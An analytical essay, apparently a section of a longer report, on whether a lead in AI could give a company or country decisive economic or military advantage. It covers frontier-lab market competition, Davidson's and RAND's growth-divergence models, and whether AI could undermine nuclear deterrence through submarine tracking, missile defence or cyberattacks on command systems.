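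Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This shows that they liked the product, but not that they would find it hard to leave. Switching may become harder as businesses connect agents to their files and build their procedures around the agents.

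More users might also give a company more data, which would improve its model and attract still more users. If this loop were strong, OpenAI should have moved further ahead of its competitors after 2022. Instead, Anthropic overtook it with a much smaller consumer business. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning on checkable problems requires no users. Customer data could still matter in narrower fields. For instance, a company that watches professional programmers accept or reject its model's work learns things it can't learn from casual conversation.

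### Scale, capital and chips

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. A $5 billion training run takes half the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion from the model, but only a tenth of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. This is a strong reason to expect only a few companies at the frontier.

Serving customers takes compute, and that cost grows with sales, which weakens the case for expecting a single dominant developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 even though revenue rose by almost half. The main cause was $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

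That price difference is evidence for another of Montgomery and Lieberman's mechanisms, the early acquisition of scarce assets. Companies that reserve chips years ahead pay less for them and leave fewer for everyone else. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on compute and related infrastructure. That is around 11 years of revenue at its October rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

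This mechanism has the best support of any in the 2026 data, but it has favoured several companies at once. Investors value both OpenAI and Anthropic at over a trillion dollars, so neither lacks capital. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI, which has far fewer customers than either, has an immense advantage in compute. Commitments to buy chips for years also carry a risk, because a company still has to pay for the chips if the price of AI collapses.

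### Brand and distribution

ChatGPT's fame has helped OpenAI with consumers, but it didn't stop businesses from choosing Anthropic. Anthropic may now have a brand advantage of its own. 方 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought and 11.4 per cent of their spending, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25 per cent of the tokens and 23 per cent of the spending. Fable's buyers therefore paid about twice as much per token as Sol's. They may have been paying for the name, but better results on difficult work could also explain the premium.

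Control of distribution has clearer effects. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, phones and office software, which probably explains much of the app's growth. Cloud providers also profit from selling other companies' models. If OpenAI's adjusted figure is right, partners kept about $20 billion of the $70 billion a year that customers were paying. Google also earns money from a competitor's success, since Anthropic has committed to buy about $121 billion of Google's cloud services. Because a distributor can do well without the best model, the leading developer is less likely to collect all the proceeds.

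### Falling prices and open-weight competition

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a common test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. A developer that stopped improving its model would soon be able to charge little for it.

The prices businesses pay have fallen more slowly, because businesses keep moving to better models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price per token in Ramp's data fell 41 per cent between March and early September 2026. Kharazian found a further drop of 21 per cent in a month that autumn. An average can fall because sellers cut prices or because buyers choose cheaper models. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*,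 cautions that no single token price represents the whole market.

Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, since any company with enough chips can sell access to them. 许 reports in *AI交易裂缝扩大* that OpenAI cut the prices of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, by up to 80 per cent within three days of Moonshot releasing Kimi K3's weights. The timing suggests a response to K3 but doesn't prove it. 许 also reports that an index of what Anthropic's customers pay for tokens fell from over $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 in October. OpenAI's index stood at $0.45.

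Anthropic's accounts show a smaller effect. Lower prices on new model versions, together with discounts, reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47.

Cheaper AI can still bring in more money if people use enough of it. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that token use by Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. Their spending then barely grew in August and September, and rose by only 1.65 per cent in October. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about a quarter between the end of July and the end of October, so Ramp's customers can't be representative of the whole market.

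### Interchangeable goods or a profitable oligopoly

Two predictions about the AI market are easy to confuse because in both, no single company dominates. One is that models will become commodities. Buyers would treat them as interchangeable, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and profits would be thin. The other is that the market will become an oligopoly, in which a few companies stay profitable because few others can afford to enter.

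The evidence fits each prediction in a different part of the market. Cheaper models look increasingly like commodities. OpenAI's deepest reported price cuts were to Luna and Terra, which Kharazian does not count as frontier models. The ones he does count (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5 per cent of spending in October, up from 67.7 per cent in September. All four come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which fits Lambert's expectation of an oligopoly of two or three laboratories.

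The companies in this oligopoly still face pressure on their profits. Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and customers that large can bargain. He also expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on prices. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) leaves open how much of the market "good enough" commodity AI will take. 许 reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, while demand for high-margin frontier models had grown only half as fast.

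Under the commodity prediction, most of the benefit goes to the people who use AI and to the owners of whatever remains scarce. That may already be happening with chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose. These changes helped chip owners and hurt model sellers.

In an oligopoly, the leading developers keep more of the gain from AI than they would in a competitive market, but they still share it with each other and with their customers. If Anthropic earned its adjusted margin of 15 per cent on $81 billion of revenue, it would make about $12 billion a year. That is a very large profit for a young company, but about 0.01 per cent of world output. Even a monopolist would leave much of the gain to its customers, who buy AI only if it's worth more to them than it costs.

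### Keeping the best AI for oneself

A developer could try to capture the rest by using its best AI to compete with its own customers. CNAS lists such internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments.

Suppose an AI system could design a drug worth $1 billion using $50 million of compute. If three developers sell equally good systems, competition pushes the price of the design towards $50 million, and the drug company that buys it keeps most of the remaining $950 million. A developer with the only such system could instead design the drug itself and keep the full $950 million. A patent would then protect the drug for up to 20 years, so a lead of a few months could produce an advantage that lasts long after competitors had matched the AI.

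The drug would still need years of clinical trials, and the developer would need factories and a sales force, or a partner that wanted a share. Software reaches the market much faster, but competitors can also copy it faster. A temporary lead may therefore be worth least in the industries that a developer could enter fastest.

A developer that competes with its customers also risks losing them, because those that feel threatened can leave as long as another laboratory sells a comparable model. Anthropic, for example, sells its models to the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, and also sells a rival tool, Claude Code. Two unnamed customers reportedly provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so losing one large customer would hurt. A developer can ignore this risk only if its AI is so far ahead that customers have no comparable alternative, or if it no longer needs their money.

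Developers have taken the internal use of their AI furthest in AI research. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. It would have little reason to fear this if it expected to be the only company to close the loop. To take nearly everything, a company would have to stay ahead of rivals using the same strategy for long enough to enter many other industries, most of which would require it to add factories, licences or staff.

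## Whether one country could outgrow all others

A large country already has the factories and workers that an AI company would need to enter many other industries. If AI made the country's economy grow faster than all others for long enough, the country could eventually produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether rivals would use force.

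### Growth that favours the larger economy

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, and two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size.

Today, a rich country can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more people. AGI could change this, because once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they then produce more output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth models in which machines do all the work and can replicate themselves.

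Davidson illustrates the effect with a hyperbola:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time in years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose country A starts with an output of 1.5 and country B with 1, they neither trade nor copy each other, and k is 0.02.

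| Year | A's output | B's output | A's yearly growth rate at that moment | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3% | 60% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 30% | 86% |
| 32 | 37.5 | 2.8 | 75% | 93% |
| 33 | 150 | 2.9 | 300% | 98% |

B nearly triples its output in those 33 years, but its share of the total falls from 40 to 2 per cent.

On this curve, A's output becomes infinite four months later, which can't happen in a real economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time taken by each trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. He thinks that is very unlikely for AI, and it seems no more likely for an economy that has to build factories. But Davidson's argument requires only superexponential growth, which can happen without output ever becoming infinite.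 He imagines two countries on the same growth path, with the leader's economy 50 per cent larger. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, and then stays at that pace, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as the follower's.

Growth may not accelerate at all. Davidson, who thinks it could, concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up significantly. There is some evidence for his view in very long-run history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population, as they would under hyperbolic growth.

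Recent theory also suggests that acceleration is possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops: research in each sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, this happens within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation assumes that recent trends in AI progress will continue, which is far from certain.

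### Trade and the need for more than half of world output

The example of A and B leaves out trade. Countries that trade extensively grow together, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc without it, that bloc would be three times as large as the American economy and, under hyperbolic growth, would grow three times as fast, so the American share of world output would shrink towards zero.

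A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks an AI leader could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1:3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8:3, or 73 per cent of the total. The same rise would take China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, or 67 per cent.

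The comparison with Britain only weakly supports this, because Britain's rivals took decades to industrialise, whereas the followers in AI are months behind. To produce eight times as much as a follower on the same path, a country needs a three-year lead if output doubles every year, or a three-month lead if it doubles every month.

A bloc of countries would outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a single country would. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But the members of a winning coalition would have to share the advantage.

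### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries, so a leader that suddenly cut off trade would lose a lot of output. Davidson supposes that output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. In that case, a leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the rest.

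How much this would hurt depends on how fast the economy is growing. If output fell to one third of its previous level, recovery would take about 37 years at 3 per cent growth, 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week. A leader might therefore accept the loss once growth was very fast. It could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

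Some suppliers could make threats too. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson suggested that ASML could turn down the leading AI company and wait six months to deal with its rival. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI could get around ASML by buying the company, stealing its data or hiring its suppliers. Davidson thought theft would fail because ASML keeps vital knowledge offline and in its employees' heads. He also thought that rebuilding its factories would take many months, even with much better AI. If he is right, a leader only six months ahead would use up much of its lead replacing ASML.

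### Diffusion through sales and foreign factories

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century.

He expects AI to spread physical technology widely even if the United States has a large lead. AI's mental work is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers and machines would then build new kinds of robots. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany. The German companies might keep most of the profit if several American companies sold such advice, though a single seller might keep most of it for itself. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, and the German government could tax what they produced.

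Each sale makes both companies richer, but it also spreads knowledge of the technology to the buyer's country, which lowers America's share of future output. Neither company has a reason to care about America's share. For America to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many profitable sales and risk losing the customers to Chinese AI companies. Its current policy is instead to promote exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) discusses whether AI could separate leading and lagging economies as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports".

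Kokotajlo thinks diffusion will matter much less, because products would be obsolete before followers had copied them. He also points out that Europeans built mines, railways and factories across their colonies without giving the colonies power. Davidson concedes that Germany might fall behind if it had to rely on older Chinese AI. But he expects Germany to get AI about as good as the leader's once rapid software progress ends, or to buy the best AI from competing American companies before then. They disagree partly about whether the leading AI would be for sale. In late 2026 it usually is, after some months of internal use.

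### The danger of setting a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to form a winning bloc for fear that a smaller bloc would later exclude them. Imagine 100 people who each control 1 per cent of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

Davidson gives several reasons why the fear might not stop them. The two he finds most convincing are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. A coalition would find it hard to rely on shared ideology, because its members would need to trust one another through decades' worth of change in a few years.

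Davidson therefore sees two likely ways that someone would make the necessary effort. The United States and its allies might extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power in one country and use obedient AI to control its trade. An ordinary democracy with competing AI companies would find it much harder. Davidson is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

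### How fast factories would have to multiply

Kokotajlo makes a much stronger claim than Davidson. He thinks that even a small country could outgrow the world with a lead of six months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. (He used Israel as an example, but granted that an Israel with only 5 per cent of the world's compute would soon lose its lead to an America with more than ten times as much.)

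The claim depends on how quickly robots and factories can build more robots and factories. The table shows a leader's share of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) after six months, assuming capital in the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| Time for the leader's capital to double | Leader that starts with 5% | Leader that starts with 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7% | 32% |
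| 3 months | 17% | 57% |
| 1 month | 77% | 96% |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that speed, neither country gets near half. Kokotajlo expects much faster growth because he thinks industrial growth will overlap with growth in AI's abilities, though he calls his forecast extremely unconfident. He also measures capital by how useful it is for further growth, so a few advanced robot factories could count for more than many old ones.

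A company would face the same problem from a smaller base. Davidson supposes it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company would have to double its capital about once a month and keep its government from stepping in. He thinks this is unlikely, though more likely than he first thought. He originally assumed that the company would begin as soon as it had AGI, and now thinks it could begin later, with much better AI.

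A country that outgrew all others might still be unable to dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but that nuclear weapons keep the United States from dominating either country.

### Resources in space

Growth on Earth will eventually run into limits on technology and resources. The leader would reach those limits first and slow down, and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could avoid being caught by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

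Whether this would increase the country's share depends on how countries compete for resources in space. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if others saw what was at stake and hurried to claim their part. If arriving first lets a country keep everyone else out, it might get more than 90 per cent. Davidson leaves open which of these would happen.

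Even if countries divided the resources of space in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output when it reaches the limits of technology. Without resources from space, the other countries would catch up over time. But if the leader has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy and materials.

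A lead matters less beyond the solar system. Ord notes that growth there is slow and cubic, because the reachable volume rises with the cube of the distance travelled. Suppose two countries expand in separate directions at the same speed, and one starts a year earlier. After ten years it has reached 1.37 times its rival's volume, but after 100 years only 1.03 times. A lasting advantage would have to come from occupying nearby resources and excluding others from them.

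This argument also depends on the country becoming able to build on an enormous scale in space before its lead runs out, and on other countries letting it do so. Both are uncertain. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, though it may not restrain a country that has outgrown all the others.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's hyperbola makes growth depend only on an economy's size. Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND, published in February 2026, follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

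- *x* is the gap in technology, meaning how good each side's AI is.
- *z* is the gap in deployment, meaning how much of its economy's work each side gives to AI.
- *h* is the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are equal and 4.6 means the leader has 100 times as much. Three equations describe how fast the gaps change:

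- change in *x* = φ + λₓ*x* + β*z*
- change in *z* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ_z*z* − τ(*z* − *h*)
- change in *h* = ψ + μ*y* + λₕ*h*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They last for a fixed number of months and then fade away.

Four links between the gaps remain. Using AI widely improves it (β), and better AI gets used more widely (ρ). A richer country buys more hardware (μ), and *y* is the gap in income per person. A shortage of hardware holds back deployment (τ), but this term applies only when *z* is larger than *h*. The leader then also learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so *h* replaces *z* in the technology equation.

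The λ terms determine how each gap changes on its own. When λ is negative, the gap shrinks as followers copy the leader, halving about every five years at −0.14. When λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the technology gap grows faster as it widens. Suppose the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good as the follower's and nothing else affects the gap. After five years, the ratio would be about 1.2 if λₓ were −0.14, and about 139 if λₓ were 0.5.

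### Two routes that need no self-improvement

RAND finds that income gaps between countries can keep growing even if AI doesn't speed up its own development and other countries steadily copy the leader's AI.

One route is a "development flywheel", in which companies learn from using AI, improve it and so use it more. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z. For example, if both λ terms are −0.2, their product is 0.04, so the gap shrinks if β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grows if both are 0.3 (a product of 0.09).

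The other way the leader could pull ahead is by using its higher income to buy chips and data centres, which let it run more AI, learn from it and earn still more. If investment responds quickly, the gap grows when β × μ is larger than λₓ × (λₕ + μ). Suppose both λ terms are −0.2 and learning from use is very strong, with β at 0.9. The gap then grows once μ passes about 0.036, which RAND treats as roughly equivalent to putting an extra 3.6 per cent of GDP a year into AI infrastructure. Worldwide spending on cloud computing in 2025 was about 0.4 per cent of world output, so the leader in this example would have to invest a far larger share of its output than the world did then.

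Both routes require countries to learn a lot from using AI, and the evidence for that is thin. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic and still lost its lead. A country might learn more than a company, because it can reorganise whole industries around AI, but nobody has measured the effect. RAND says its range for β has no empirical precedent.

The hardware route changes how to interpret episodes such as DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Sytsma argues in a summary for RAND that efficient methods can close a gap in capability while leaving gaps in deployment and infrastructure. The same reasoning could favour China, which might lead in deployment and infrastructure without having the best models.

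### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
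|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

A hundredfold gap here means the leader's income per person reaches at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, if the leader invested a tenth of its income in hardware, its annual hardware spending per person would be ten times the follower's income per person. If a country with 4 per cent of the world's people had 100 times everyone else's income per person, it would produce about 81 per cent of world output.

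In the remaining runs, about 28 per cent of the total, the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. RAND counts these as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, which few people would call decisive.

A longer head start made divergence more severe but hardly more frequent. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, while the share in which the gap closed stayed near 20 per cent. This is because, in the model's equations, the λ terms and the links between the gaps determine whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks. The head start only determines how large the gap is when those effects become dominant. If the model is right, a few extra months in front can't give the leader a permanent advantage over followers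 who would otherwise have caught up.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λₓ). Hardware investment drove 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel drove two. Runs with self-reinforcing technology typically took about ten years to reach that gap, and the fastest took three. The others typically took about 14.5 years.

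### Why the shares are not probabilities

These results depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't mean there is a roughly even chance that one country will become 100 times as rich as another.

He drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62.5 per cent of those draws are positive, so he assumed self-reinforcing technology in most runs. Within the ranges he used, a positive λₓ always makes the gap grow, so at most about 37.5 per cent of runs could have converged, and about 21 per cent did.

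Self-reinforcing technology was present in about 2,500 runs, and 1,942 of these, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached that gap, and more than half converged. With the rest of the model unchanged, a 10 per cent chance of self-reinforcement implies about a 13 per cent chance of a hundredfold gap. A 50 per cent chance implies about 42 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance implies about 70 per cent.

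Even the 78 per cent figure depends on how strong the self-reinforcement is and how long it lasts. To set the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of the progress would affect the quality of AI in the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up to itself. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year.

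This number is a speed at which the gap widens, but the model multiplies λₓ by the size of the gap, *x*. The two match only when *x* is 1, where the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the gap widens faster in the model than the estimate implies.

The model also holds λₓ constant for 20 years. If λₓ were 0.5, a leader whose technology began 1.5 times as good as a follower's would end with a ratio more than 3,800 digits long. RAND accepts that the equations are only an approximation. It also accepts that gaps might stop growing at some very large size if followers caught up faster from further behind, which it says would also make divergence less common.

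A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for the whole period. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimated that by 2045 an economy with AI doing at least 90 per cent of its research work could be growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than one that used AI only as a tool. This suggests that, for a hundredfold gap to open, the leader would have to automate nearly all its research early and the follower would have to go without comparable AI for two decades. That looks implausible while Chinese developers are less than a year behind American ones.

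RAND's model also leaves out the main obstacles Davidson identifies. It has only two sides, so other countries cannot form a bloc against the leader. It assumes copying happens at a steady rate and does not model trade in goods or AI services. It also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and stays under control. The results are therefore good evidence that economic feedback could make a lead permanent under some conditions, but they are a poor guide to how likely those conditions are.

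### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by responding late. He took the runs that had ended in such a gap and had the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. In the tougher policy, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and slows both its research and its use of AI. The milder policy, "ecosystem containment", limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

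| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, in which strong denial worked about 25 per cent of the time if the follower began early. It fits the other runs less well, because in those runs force mattered a great deal even at a fivefold gap, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

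The policies Sytsma tested also did poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because they were small. The strong version of denial lowers λₓ by 0.06. Since the positive values range up to 0.50, this could stop the technology from reinforcing itself in only about 12 per cent of them, close to the 11.5 per cent of runs it rescued. The simulations therefore give little evidence about a follower that could do more, for example by stealing the leader's research AI and using it to catch up.

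## Whether a lead becomes military dominance

A country that outgrew all others would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, the country would have to prevent retaliation or limit the damage to a level its own leaders would accept.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly". They contrast it with "subnuclear dominance", in which AI gives a country sweeping advantages in non-nuclear conflict but leaves its rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. Subnuclear dominance might be enough to conquer a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

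The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will give any country more than an advantage in conventional war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so it can hold out on issues it cares about more than its opponent does.

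### How certain an attacker would have to be

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a country could take this ability away from a rival by destroying the rival's weapons, disabling the systems that command them, or shooting down whatever the rival launched.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a first strike. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the chance of disarming the rival, *D* the damage if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of striking. The attacker breaks even when

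π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with an even chance of success is justified only if victory is worth at least 1,020. That threshold falls to about 122 with a 90 per cent chance of success, and to about 20 with a 99 per cent chance. An attacker therefore needs to be nearly certain of success unless it values victory about as much as it fears nuclear war.

It is hard for an attacker to be nearly certain of destroying all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, because it has to destroy so many at once. If the rival had 110 of them, and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all would be only 33 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be 90 per cent. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

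Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so even an excellent AI system's estimate might be impossible to verify beforehand. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are hard to find because the oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern ones are very quiet. AI might detect them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface.

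Better software could search existing recordings within weeks, but continuous tracking would take a lot of new equipment. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large fleets of radar satellites, laser satellites that can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them once found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar fleet in 2028.

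A defender could jam the sensors used to find its submarines, or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy hunters. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

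Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, are more vulnerable to a sudden advance in software. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them quickly. Speed matters a great deal because a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite saw it, compared with about 79 square kilometres after five minutes.

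However, the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys or make the trucks faster. Doubling their speed quadruples the area the attacker has to search. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites.

### Missile defence

A country that could shoot down the surviving missiles would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. But if 20 missiles survived and the defence had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of stopping them all. At 99 per cent each, the chance would be 82 per cent.

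AI could soon improve the software that predicts a missile's path and tells warheads from decoys, but building interceptors would take much longer. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors much cheaper by automating engineering, testing and paperwork. He expects that a country with an AI lead will be able to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack.

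That would be a hundredfold fall, though. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies suggest that even a tenfold fall would be difficult. Production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of their spending, so even AI that made all their research and administration free would cut total costs by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale argues that components could get much cheaper too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

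An attacker can also get around missile defences. Fearon notes that Russia is developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, and that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's cities in advance. A perfect missile shield would give states a strong reason to try such methods.

### Disabling the command system

A cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system is the route to military dominance that depends most on software, so AI might produce one within weeks. The attack could block early warnings or delay an order to retaliate. The target would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the target's nuclear weapons before then.

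Lalwani says the American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command centres. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Fearon recommends cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and using codes printed on paper. Even Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but might confuse or delay it.

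Retaliation may not require a working command system. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership.

### Drones and new weapons

Mass-produced autonomous weapons could give whoever leads in AI a large advantage in conventional war. AI might design a better drone in weeks, but an army needs factories to make it in large numbers and soldiers or robots that know how to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer territory but also helped Ukraine hold back Russia, so they don't always favour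 the attacker.

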